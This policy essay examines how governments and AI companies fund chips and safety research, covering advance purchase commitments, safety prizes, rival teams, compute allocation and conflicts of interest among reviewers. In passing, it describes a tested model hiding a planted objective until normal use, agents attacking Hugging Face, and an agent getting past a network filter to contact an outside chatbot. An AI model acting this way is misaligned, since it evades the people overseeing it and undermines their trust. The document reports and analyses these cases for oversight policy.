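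Two of the most prominent British candidates, Fractile (founded in 2022) and Olix (founded in 2024), did not need the promise to get started. The sum is also small compared with what such companies raise from investors. If a firm had a one-in-three chance of winning the whole £150 million and would keep half of it after paying to make the chips, the promise would be worth £25 million to it on average. Fractile raised more than £500 million in a single funding round in November 2026. Few firms would decide whether to develop a chip based on an expected £25 million.

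The contract could still help a firm that already has a design. The government argues that technologies "prove themselves in real systems" when they are deployed, and a chip running in a national supercomputer would reassure other customers. This makes the scheme closer to Pfizer's advance order for vaccines, or to Frontier's agreements with carbon-removal companies, than to the pneumococcal commitment. DSIT could make the later £250 million a true commitment, but it would have to publish a specification and a price soon and promise to buy from every firm that meets them, up to a stated quantity. Firms would then have about three years before the second phase of the supercomputer opens.

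### A target that moves

A chip that is outstanding today may be ordinary in two years because established suppliers keep improving theirs, whereas a vaccine that protects children today will probably protect them just as well then. DSIT therefore has to decide whether to set a fixed threshold or tie it to the best chip on sale at delivery.

Suppose the best chip on sale in mid-2026 does 100 units of work per pound spent on the chip and its electricity. DSIT could require the new chip to do 200 units per pound, or to be 50% better than the best one on sale in early 2028. The table compares the two rules after 18 months.

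| Yearly improvement in the best chip | Best chip in early 2028 | A chip that just meets the fixed threshold of 200 | Threshold if 50% better than the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 131 | 52% better than the best | 197 |
| 50% | 184 | 9% better | 276 |
| 80% | 241 | 17% worse | 362 |

With a fixed threshold, the firm knows what it has to build, and the government takes the risk that progress elsewhere makes the target too easy. At the fastest rate of improvement in the table, the government would have to buy chips worse than those any customer could order from an established supplier. Delay has the same effect. If the best chip improves by 50% a year and the new chip arrives a year late, it will be 27% worse than the best on sale if it just meets the threshold.

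A relative threshold protects the government from this but makes the firm's reward depend on its rivals. The firm has to settle its design long before it knows whether it needs 197 units or 362, so it will want a higher price for taking that risk. In the earlier example of a firm that spends £80 million on development, cutting its chance of success from 60% to 40% raises the break-even price from £2,333 to £3,000 per unit.

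Relative thresholds are also easier to dispute. An established supplier might disqualify a newcomer by announcing a chip it cannot yet deliver in quantity, or by briefly cutting its price. The contract would have to define "on sale", for example as available for DSIT to buy in the quantity it needs within three months.

One compromise is a relative threshold with a ceiling. If DSIT required a 50% advantage but never more than 300 units, the thresholds in the table would be 197, 276 and 300. A firm that designed for 300 would be sure to qualify, and even at the fastest rate the government would get a chip 24% better than the best on sale. A simpler option is a threshold that stays fixed until the delivery date and then rises each month. This penalises delay without making the firm responsible for its rivals' progress.

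Once firms have started work, any other change should only make the target easier, as in the pneumococcal commitment. DSIT has said it will adapt the supercomputer's requirements as technology advances. This is sensible for the machine as a whole, but raising a chip supplier's threshold after the firm had invested would bring back the hold-up problem.

"Work per pound" also leaves open what to measure. In City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*, Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, complained that existing chips produce about 40 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that speed, he said, the longest outputs take a month. Operators can often speed up each user's answers by serving fewer users at once, but each answer then costs more. A threshold based only on speed would reward this, while one based only on cost would give no credit for the faster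 output Fractile is trying to achieve. A chip can also run faster by using less precise arithmetic, which may make the model's answers worse.

DSIT could deal with this by setting a minimum speed and a maximum cost, and checking the accuracy of the answers. Testers should use some models the firms have not seen, so that a firm cannot tune its chip to the test. The Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA set up to test new AI hardware on realistic work, would be an obvious place to do this. The government is giving the lab at least £20 million on top of ARIA's £50 million, but has not said that the lab will test chips for the commitment. The government also wants the lab to show British hardware to large customers, which could put pressure on the staff to produce flattering results.

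### The state as shareholder and customer

On 30 July 2026, one day after DSIT described the chip award as still to come, the government announced that it had bought shares in Olix, which was valued at more than $1 billion. It invested through Sovereign AI, its venture fund for young AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). In November, Sovereign AI and the state-owned British Business Bank joined the funding round that valued Fractile at over £5 billion.

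The Cabinet Office did not say in either announcement whether the company had bid for the chip contract. Both companies are obvious candidates, and when the UK government launched the Hardware Plan, it named them as examples of companies it was backing.

The state's financial interest in the award is probably modest. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* gives the fund's typical investment as £1–10 million but withholds individual amounts as confidential. A £10 million stake in a company worth £5 billion is 0.2%. If winning the contract added £300 million to the company's value, Sovereign AI's shares would gain £600,000, which is small compared with a £150 million purchase. A £10 million stake in a company worth £750 million would gain £4 million from the same increase. These figures leave out the British Business Bank's shares in Fractile.

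Reputation may matter more than money. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Fractile "represents the very best of British ambition". Rejecting its chip after that would embarrass him and damage a company the state had just helped to finance, so officials might be tempted to relax the test or extend the deadline. Rival companies may expect this and decide not to bid, leaving DSIT with fewer chips to choose from. They may also worry that confidential details in their bids will reach officials who own part of a competitor.

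The two roles have overlapped from an early stage. In February, an official in the Sovereign AI Unit requested the outside help for the chip commitment. The government has also said the fund will "build a pipeline for deployment" into public AI infrastructure, including the programme that is buying the chips. It therefore intends some of the companies it invests in to become its suppliers.

The government argues that a new chip company faces several risks at once, and that no single kind of support removes them all. Investment pays for development, while orders provide customers. The government also argues that British inventions have too often made their money abroad, and that investing helps to keep companies, skills and supply chains in the UK. Taxpayers could also benefit, because a public order that makes a company more valuable increases the value of the state's shares.

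These are reasons for the state to do both jobs, but the same people don't have to do both. DSIT could publish the threshold before it opens any bids, have an outside laboratory run the tests, and exclude anyone who manages the state's shares from the decision. It could also disclose the size of each stake to the other bidders.

Sovereign AI is now buying more itself. In December 2026, it awarded the first two contracts in a separate £180 million programme, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One went to Arondite, which will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other to Doubleword, which aims to make the government's use of computing power cheaper. The programme pays companies to develop technology for a stated public need and lets them keep the intellectual property, so it is closer to a grant than to an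 advance market commitment.

### Adding security to the specification

The simplest way for the government to buy some AI safety in advance is to include it in the specification for a product it already wants. The Hardware Plan describes CHERI, a British processor technology that can block whole classes of attacks that exploit memory errors in software. The government is spending £18 million on hardware security research and says it can use procurement to set expectations for security. It could require the chips it buys to resist certain attacks and pay testers to attempt those attacks.

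A security requirement would suit an advance market commitment well, because security researchers can specify many attacks precisely and the government would use the chips itself. But it could exclude chips whose designers had not planned for it, so DSIT would have to announce it early. It would also do little to ensure that the models running on the chips behave as their developers intend.

### Paying for AI safety results

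A commitment to buy AI safety research would need to specify a testable result. For example, a fund might offer £50 million for a method that finds at least 90% of the hidden objectives that testers have planted in AI models. AI safety funders have so far relied mainly on grants, but they have also offered several rewards for results.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered up to $50,000 for ideas on how to make an AI model report what it knows, even when people would find a different answer more convincing. Because it had no test for success, its researchers judged each idea by trying to think of a situation in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. In effect, the centre bought promising ideas from people it might never have found through a grant competition.

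The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched the same year, had a more measurable goal, offering up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones, since these might reveal faults in how developers train them. Eleven entries won the smallest prize of $5,000, and none won a larger one. Researchers at Google later tried the eleven tasks on a larger model, and only four still showed the original pattern, though the entries had been accurate about the models available at the time. A funder that wants a lasting result, like a chip buyer, has to write a specification before the technology changes.

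DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025, paid $4 million to the team whose system was best at finding and repairing flaws in software. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what each system should find. The challenge was a contest rather than a promise to pay everyone who reached a standard, but it shows that funders can test some safety work fairly objectively.

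Most alignment research lacks a test of this kind. The Alignment Project's advisers who want mathematical guarantees would write a very different specification from those who want to learn from human intelligence. A commitment limited to one of these approaches would lose much of the benefit of a parallel programme. A commitment covering all of them might have to pay for "substantial progress", and researchers could not rely on a committee's later view of what that meant.

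Supporters of paying for results can reply that a funder does not have to specify alignment as a whole. It can start with narrower problems, such as finding planted faults, and use grants for the rest. It can also pay people to develop tests first. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, awarded $250,000 in prizes for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems. If researchers came to trust one of these measures, a later commitment could use it as a specification.

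**Tests that people can game.** A large reward gives researchers a strong reason to satisfy the test instead of solving the problem. A method might detect planted objectives by recognising how the testers planted them, and then miss one that arose naturally in training. Suppose 10% of entries contain a method that really works. It passes the test 90% of the time, while an entry that doesn't really work passes 30% of the time. The chance that an entry which passes really works is only

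0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

If every entry also has to pass a second test, and the two results are independent, the chance rises to 50%. With a third it rises to 75%. The funder can make the tests more independent by having separate teams write them in secret, using different ways of planting the objectives. It could also pay half the reward at first and the rest two years later if nobody has found a serious failure, and offer a smaller reward to anyone who finds one. Small groups might need grants while they wait for the second payment.

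None of this fully solves the problem if the model can detect when it is being tested. It might hide an objective from every test and pursue it only in normal use. A mathematical proof would not have this weakness, though it would cover only the property the researchers managed to define.

The pneumococcal commitment paid for each dose, and each dose could be given to only one child. But any AI company can copy a published safety method for almost nothing, so there may be no units to sell, and each company would prefer another to pay for the research.

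Suppose a project costs £10 million and would be worth £3 million to each of five AI companies. It is worth £15 million to them together, but no company would pay £10 million to get £3 million in return. If the project is sure to succeed, each could pledge £2 million on condition that all five do the same, and each would gain £1 million overall. A company that refused would stop the project and lose that gain. This works less well with many companies, because a single refusal stops the project. A government could also pay the whole £10 million, since the public benefits too.

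Supporters see this as an argument for a single large reward, since the winner doesn't have to make its money by restricting access. The funder can make publication a condition of payment. DARPA did something similar when it had the finalists in its cyber challenge release their systems as open-source software.

Matched funding, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is another way to address the shortage of money. The funder matches each dollar from other donors up to a limit, which gives people a reason to contribute to work that benefits everyone. Nobody has to write a specification, but the match rewards fundraising, so the quality of the research depends on how well the other donors choose. A match also adds less than it seems to if the funder would have given the money anyway.

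A commitment could instead pay each time an AI company uses a safety method on a new model, with the company covering part of the cost. The fund would pay nothing if no company thought a method was worth its share of the cost, as with the "kill switch" that Kremer and colleagues proposed for vaccines. But companies might also refuse a useful method because it delayed a product or revealed an embarrassing fault. A company and a supplier could also agree to run a useless check and split the subsidy, so the fund would still need independent experts to confirm that the method works.

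## Running rival teams towards the same goal

In 1942, scientists working on the American atomic bomb had four ways to make fissile material, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction, but could not tell which would work. Three of the methods separated uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, from the ordinary kind. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, centrifuges spun the gas, and machines called calutrons used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms. The fourth method made plutonium in a nuclear reactor.

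### How the Manhattan Project chose its methods

That May, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, asked for advice on every approach "regardless of cost", according to Atomic Archive's *Continuing Efforts on Isotope Separation*. He consulted the leaders of the S-1 Section, which oversaw the research. They could not pick a front-runner, so they recommended building pilot plants for all four methods and planning for full production.

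In June, Bush set up a smaller group, the S-1 Executive Committee, to supervise the research and keep reviewing the technical outlook. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* lists the group's six members. Three of them, Harold Urey, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, directed research on the competing methods, so they were judging their own work and one another's.

At one point the committee considered backing only Lawrence's electromagnetic method, according to Atomic Archive's *Isotope Separation Methods*. In November, it instead approved a plan to cancel the centrifuge and take the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. The committee gave gaseous diffusion a lower priority than the first pile or the electromagnetic plant, according to Atomic Archive's *Time for Decisions*.

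General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, wanted one more opinion. On 18 November he appointed a committee under Warren Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the project from a manufacturing standpoint. The other three active members came from DuPont, the chemical company that was about to take on the pile. The committee spent less than two weeks visiting laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley.

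The Lewis committee nearly reversed the earlier ranking. It thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance and that the pile might produce the earliest result. It estimated that Lawrence would need at least 22,000 calutron cells to make one kilogram of uranium-235 a day. It recommended building only 110, which at that rate would take about 20 days to make the 100 grams physicists wanted for measurements.

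The committee preferred diffusion even though the diffusion team was not the best run. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 electromagnetic separation process wins approval*, the committee found the direction of the diffusion research poorly defined, whereas Lawrence's group was well organised and enthusiastic.

Lawrence objected, as did James Conant, who chaired the S-1 Executive Committee. Conant pointed out that the diffusion plant would produce no enriched uranium until all of it was running, while calutrons could start work as soon as engineers installed them. On 10 December 1942, the Military Policy Committee, which was in overall charge, settled on an electromagnetic plant with 500 tanks. President Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December.

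| Method | S-1 Executive Committee | Lewis committee | Final plan and first cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Full scale, with lower priority | Full scale, with the best overall chance | Full scale, $150 million |
| Pile | Full scale | Pilot and full-scale piles, with a chance of the earliest result | Full scale, $100 million |
| Electromagnetic | Full scale | More development and a small plant | Intermediate plant, $10 million and likely to grow |
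| Centrifuge | Cancel | Not reviewed | Limited research only |

Two groups of experts had looked at the same methods within a month and disagreed about which was best, so the government paid for all three methods. Bush wrote in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) that he had hoped to have only one or two methods left by then, but that it did "not seem safe" to drop any more.

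### How the rival methods came to work together

By the end of the war, the uranium plants were working as one system. Engineers had struggled to make a barrier for the diffusion plant, so in late summer 1943 the project dropped the most troublesome part of the design. The diffusion plant would now enrich uranium to only about 50%, and a larger electromagnetic plant would finish the enrichment, according to Atomic Archive's *Downgrading K-25*.

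Both plants were still in serious trouble in spring 1944, when help came from outside the project. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the US Navy, was separating uranium by thermal diffusion, using tall columns with one hot wall and one cold wall. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from work on the bomb. Bush and Conant had considered the method in 1942 and thought it would take too long. A review in early 1943 recommended expanding the work but not using it to replace gaseous diffusion, according to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*.

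In April 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory designing the bomb, suggested using Abelson's method for just the first step of enrichment, because even slightly enriched uranium would let the electromagnetic plant produce more. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, about 20 times as many as Abelson had, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running.

By spring 1945 the three processes were running in series. Thermal diffusion raised the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23%, and the calutrons raised it to about 89%, high enough for a weapon. The plutonium route worked too. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used uranium, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium.

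Historians of the project estimate that adding the fourth plant sped up the Hiroshima bomb by only about a week, though Groves later wrote that he should have started the plant sooner and made it bigger. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses the case to argue that managers can sometimes combine parallel approaches, or add new ones along the way, instead of choosing between them.

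Earlier reviewers had mostly asked whether thermal diffusion could supply a bomb on its own. A review board could make the same mistake by asking only which team should win. To avoid this, it could also ask at each review whether one team's partial result would solve a problem for another.

Most funders cannot copy the way the Manhattan Project handled disagreement. In December 1942 Bush expected the entire programme to cost about $400 million. By mid-1944 the project was spending that much every four months, according to the Department of Energy, and it eventually cost more than $2 billion. Its leaders feared that Germany was up to a year ahead, so they were willing to pay for plants that might be useless. SPRIND has €125 million for ten AI teams, so it has to drop some that might have succeeded.

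### What rival teams gain and lose by sharing

The Navy's work shows both an advantage and a disadvantage of keeping teams apart. Because Abelson had his own funding and laboratory, he could continue with thermal diffusion, a method that the bomb project's leaders had passed over. But Bush would not give the Navy data on reactors, and Groves knew little about Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him. The bomb project therefore started using the method later than it could have.

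Sharing saves money when teams would otherwise do the same work twice. Suppose two teams have €10 million each, and each would spend €3 million building the same software. If one builds it for both, the programme saves €3 million, or 15% of its budget.

The danger is that a mistake in the shared software could ruin both projects. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that causes failure, and that without a fault each team has a one-in-three chance of success. If the teams build their own software, each has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

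1 − 0.7² = 51%

If they share, that chance is

0.9 × (1 − (2/3)²) = 50%

Saving €3 million is probably worth one percentage point. Sharing an untested scientific assumption is more dangerous because it can make every team fail together, as in the earlier example of ten approaches. Teams should therefore share reliable tools more readily than uncertain ideas.

Competition also affects what teams are willing to share. Suppose the next stage has a fixed number of places, and a team values a place at €8 million. Spending €0.5 million on better data would raise its chance of a place from 60% to 70%, which is worth €0.8 million if it can keep the data to itself. If it has to share the data immediately and every rival benefits equally, its chance stays at 60% and it has lost €0.5 million. It will therefore not collect the data, even though the whole programme would have benefited.

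A team that spent two months on an idea that didn't work could save its rivals two months by telling them, but it gains nothing by doing so. The funder could give it a reason to share by counting a well-documented failure in its favour at the next review.

### Rules for sharing

One compromise is to delay disclosure. Teams would give the funder a dated record of their results, and the funder would pass it to the other teams only after the next review. If a SPRIND team made a discovery in November 2026, it would keep its advantage until the review in February 2027, and the remaining teams could use the discovery in the second stage. The delay also gives rivals time to reach the same result independently, which would be good evidence that the result is right. A serious safety problem should be an exception, because other teams may be about to run into it.

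The funder can also supply things every team needs. In the Manhattan Project, one group bought uranium ore for all the methods, so the laboratories did not have to compete for it. An AI funder could do the same with processors, licensed data and software for recording experiments. It could also provide common test sets and keep a second set in reserve in case the first proves faulty.

A funder can go further and merge two teams. If two independent teams each have a 30% chance of success, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, so merging them at the same total cost makes sense only if the combined team has a better chance than that. This might happen if each team has solved the problem that is holding up the other. It is less likely if they are merging because both are short of money.

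The uranium plants gained some of the benefits of a merger without merging. Different companies ran the three plants, but Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer, coordinated the flow of uranium between them. AI teams could similarly exchange a dataset or a trained model in an agreed format while keeping their own staff and research plans.

Intellectual property terms determine what happens to results that teams don't share voluntarily. Teams in the SPRIND challenge own what they produce but may have to license results they fail to commercialise. These licences are non-exclusive, and the team negotiates the price with each company. SPRIND may use and develop the results for its own purposes, but it cannot simply hand them to another company.

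These terms protect a team's incentive to invest, but they do little to help teams learn from one another during the challenge. A company that is still trying to sell its technology has not obviously failed to commercialise it, so a rival might wait years for a licence. A funder could instead require teams to let one another use their results for research during the programme. Each team would keep the right to charge for commercial use. Some companies would refuse to apply on those terms, particularly if their main asset was a method that a rival could learn by using it once.

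Safety research is a special case because all the teams may benefit from the same finding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that the US government compel leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and collaborate on safety, while letting them carry on low-risk commercial work separately. But safety research can also make a model more capable, so a company might have to give rivals something of commercial value.

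### How AI companies divide computing power

Rival teams inside an AI company usually need the same processors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Processor time given to one team is therefore unavailable to the others.

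Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a 2025 podcast interview that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects every month or two, and that the allocation of computing power helps show staff the company's priorities. Greg Brockman, the company's president, the same year described the process of dividing up processors as "pain and suffering". He said that senior leaders first split them between research and products, and that research leaders then divide their share.

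These are the leaders' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check how closely the company follows them. With 300 projects to rank, the leaders also have to rely heavily on other people's summaries. If they spent two eight-hour days ranking them, each project would get about three minutes.

Some companies have reduced internal competition by merging teams. In April 2023, Google combined Google Brain, one of its research groups, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress. Jeff Dean, who became chief scientist, later recalled writing a memo that criticised the company for spreading its processors, people and ideas across separate efforts. A month before the merger, The Information reported that the two groups were putting aside a long rivalry to compete with OpenAI.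 The merger reduced duplicated work but left Google with one fewer independent group deciding how to build a large model.

In August 2025, Meta split its new superintelligence division into groups for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. In October, it cut about 600 jobs from the division but, according to press reports, spared the group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who led the division, told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Faster decisions are an advantage, but some of those conversations might have revealed mistakes.

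In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on keeping superintelligent AI under control. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. If the total doubled every six months, the same processors would make up 5% of it after one year and about 1% after two.

In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike's statement supports the report of a shortage but does not show what share of computing power the team received.

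An outsider would still find it hard to check such a promise. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, but the figure relied on rough labels. The company also plans its computing power as a whole, not by type of work. A more useful promise would state how many processor-hours the safety team will receive each quarter, define what counts as safety work, and require the company to publish how many hours the team used.

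### A model of how much to spend on safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether an AI company that devotes more computing power to safety research should take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. His model covers 18 months in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At the start, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

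Total computing power doubles every six months. Research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so halving a company's share reduces its speed to about 71% of what it would otherwise be. This delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the slower company does more of its work later, when it has more processors.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is the share of computing power spent on safety, the speed of learning, compared with the speed at 5%, is

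½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company also learns from studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only 21%.

The model contains two kinds of danger. One depends on how long the company operates a powerful model, and the other on how much more powerful it makes the next one. At any moment, the risk is

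(danger from operating + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

where S is the safety knowledge gained so far. Slower research leaves more time to gain knowledge but also means more months of operating dangerous models. If the risks over the whole period add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is

1 − e^(−H)

Gan starts with a probability of 75%, which he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Halving H would reduce it to 50%.

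He then caps the service customers can lose at 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, and caps any delay at 12 months. The table shows some of the results.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay, with constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, with more safety work early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
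| Research pays, if customers could not use more computing power | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Devoting computing power to safety works better early because the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows. It also takes less away from customers, since the company has fewer processors and weaker models at that stage. When the allocation can change more often, the best plan that draws on customers' share starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, a similar plan reduces it to 14%.

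Whether to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on what happens after the 18 months, when capability research is no longer needed and half of the processors become free. Slowing the research does much more harm if customers can use those processors immediately, because it then delays a large improvement in service. In the main version of the model, taking computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers when customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the total.

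This answer depends on the starting shares and on how much customers value extra service. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, it should be the one to give up computing power, regardless of how much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that a company in this position should slow capability research. But he acknowledges that the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

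Gan also tested whether a company could commit to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. When safety research did not make models more capable, the commitment raised the probability of catastrophe by no more than 0.15 percentage points compared with the best informed choice he tested, under the same limit on lost service. When it did, the difference could reach 5.9 points. The definition of safety work therefore matters, because money spent under that heading might also speed up the arrival of dangerous models.

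The probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption may be that the danger ends after 18 months. In a version of the model where the danger continues, the fixed plan paid for by customers leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. The model also includes only one company, which follows its instructions, and represents competitors only through the 12-month limit on delay.

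The model's biggest limitation for a review board is that it treats safety research as a single activity. It can show why a company might spend more on safety and do so early, but not how to divide the money between rival safety teams whose methods may all fail.

### Who can halt one team or all of them

Competition can encourage a team to take risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose two teams each have an even chance of winning a contract worth €8 million. Skipping a month of safety checks raises a team's chance to 60%, which is worth an extra €0.8 million on average. It also creates a 1% chance of an accident costing €200 million, but the team can lose at most €10 million before going bankrupt. The team's expected loss from an accident is therefore only €0.1 million, while the total expected cost is €2 million.

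Each of two rival teams does better by skipping safety checks, whatever the other does. But if both skip them, neither gains an advantage and the risk of an accident roughly doubles. The funder can prevent this by requiring the same checks of every team and stopping any team that skips them.

How many teams a halt should cover depends on the cause of the problem. If one team has set up its own network badly, the funder can stop that team and let the rest continue. If the problem lies in software that all the teams use, or in behaviour that similar models are likely to share, the funder should stop them all until it knows more. Stopping everyone also keeps the teams in the same order, though competitors outside the programme can carry on. A team that reports a danger should get the lost time back before its next review, or it will have a strong reason to keep quiet.

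OpenAI halted work at both levels in 2026. In July, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In its September post *Path to Astra*, it said it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The second halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of an OpenAI report. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

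OpenAI announced these as company decisions and does not appear to have said which person or committee made them. In 2024, it said that a safety committee of its board could delay a new model's release. Stopping a training run is a separate power, and it may matter more when the danger comes from an unreleased model.

OpenAI said it would restart training only when confident in its additional safeguards. The company must therefore judge its own safeguards while its processors sit idle and its competitors continue. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to have independent auditors assess their internal controls and a board committee oversee the results. An auditor could tell a board whether the safeguards worked, but would need separate authority to keep training stopped.

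The Foundation for American Innovation's 2023 proposal would have required companies to train their riskiest models in secure government-owned data centres, under official oversight. Officials could then have stopped a training run without the company's agreement. But the proposal's aim was to build more powerful models sooner and study them safely, so officials would also have been under pressure to let training continue.

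For a smaller programme, the funder could let any team member or safety officer stop an experiment immediately, and require someone with no stake in the team's success to approve the restart. A false alarm would usually set the team back a few days. The funder would need to write these rules into the contracts before work begins, along with who pays for staff and reserved processors during a halt. A small company that has to cover those costs itself may be unable to afford to report a danger.

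## Who sits on the board, who decides and who checks it

Many of the people who understand the newest AI research also work for, advise or compete with the applicants for funding. If a funder appoints them to the board, they may favour their friends or their own line of work, but reviewers with no ties may not recognise a good proposal.

### What connected reviewers know and whom they favour

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li used almost 100,000 NIH grant applications to measure the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias. She counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

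Connected applicants might win more grants simply because reviewers cite good researchers. To account for this, Li compared the effects of connections to permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence, but the two groups are similarly qualified. If two equally good applicants at the same meeting each have two connected reviewers, both permanent in one case and both temporary in the other, any difference in their success should come from the permanent members' extra influence. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that the quality of such applicants was statistically similar.

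Li then had to separate favouritism from knowledge. Favouritism helps all connected applicants, while better knowledge helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones, so she needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Researchers who apply for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the work, so they publish it even if they are turned down. Li matched applications to these papers and counted their citations, leaving out papers published late enough for the grant to have improved them.

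Li found that both bias and expertise affected NIH committees' decisions. Each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at identifying strong applications when a permanent member worked in the same area. Treating connected applicants like everyone else would have removed both the favouritism and the benefit of that knowledge, and the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2–3%. Li (2017) concluded in the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate the costs of bias".

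Li also modelled how a biased expert advises a committee, and a simple example shows when such an expert is worth having. Suppose proposals are worth anything from 0 to 16 to the funder, with all values equally likely, and the same money would produce a value of 10 elsewhere. An impartial expert recommends every proposal worth more than 10. An expert with a bias of 2, meaning that she gains 2 from seeing her own field funded, recommends everything above 8. A neutral outsider who can tell only whether a proposal is in the better half also recommends everything above 8. The funder should prefer the expert if her bias is less than 2, and the outsider if it is more. If her bias is above 6, the proposals she recommends are worth less than 10 on average, so the funder should ignore her, and her field then gets nothing even for its best proposals.

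Li's estimate covers only people who applied. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she warned that a "clubby" field might discourage minority students and students at rural universities from becoming researchers. She said in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* that researchers who expect bias may also put less effort into their work and applications. In the experiments with university researchers, however, evaluators marked down proposals close to their own field.

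The more important limit for AI boards is that Li studied intellectual connections. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has much less at stake than one who founded the applicant's organisation or owns shares in it. Li's results are a good reason to keep people who know an approach on the board, but they don't support letting members vote on their own companies.

They also suggest that by choosing board members, a funder partly chooses which approaches it will back. If no member works on an approach, nobody on the board will favour it or easily see its merits. Before the first selection, the funder could list the approaches in the applications and find an outside specialist for any that the board doesn't cover.

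### Ties between advisers and the Alignment Project

When the Alignment Project opened in July 2025, it had seven advisers, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Five held university posts, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one ran Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

One of the advisers, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the project's first 60 grants. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to judge how reliable information is and make its reasoning easier to inspect. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. OpenAI also helps fund the project, but AISI announced this in February 2026, about seven months after the government named Kolter as an adviser.

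AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications, but did not say whether any adviser took part. The government described the project as "guided by" its advisory board, but did not explain what powers the board had. These facts show that conflicts of interest were possible, but they are not evidence that Bengio or Kolter influenced an award. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so a proposal from his organisation would be a strong candidate in most competitions.

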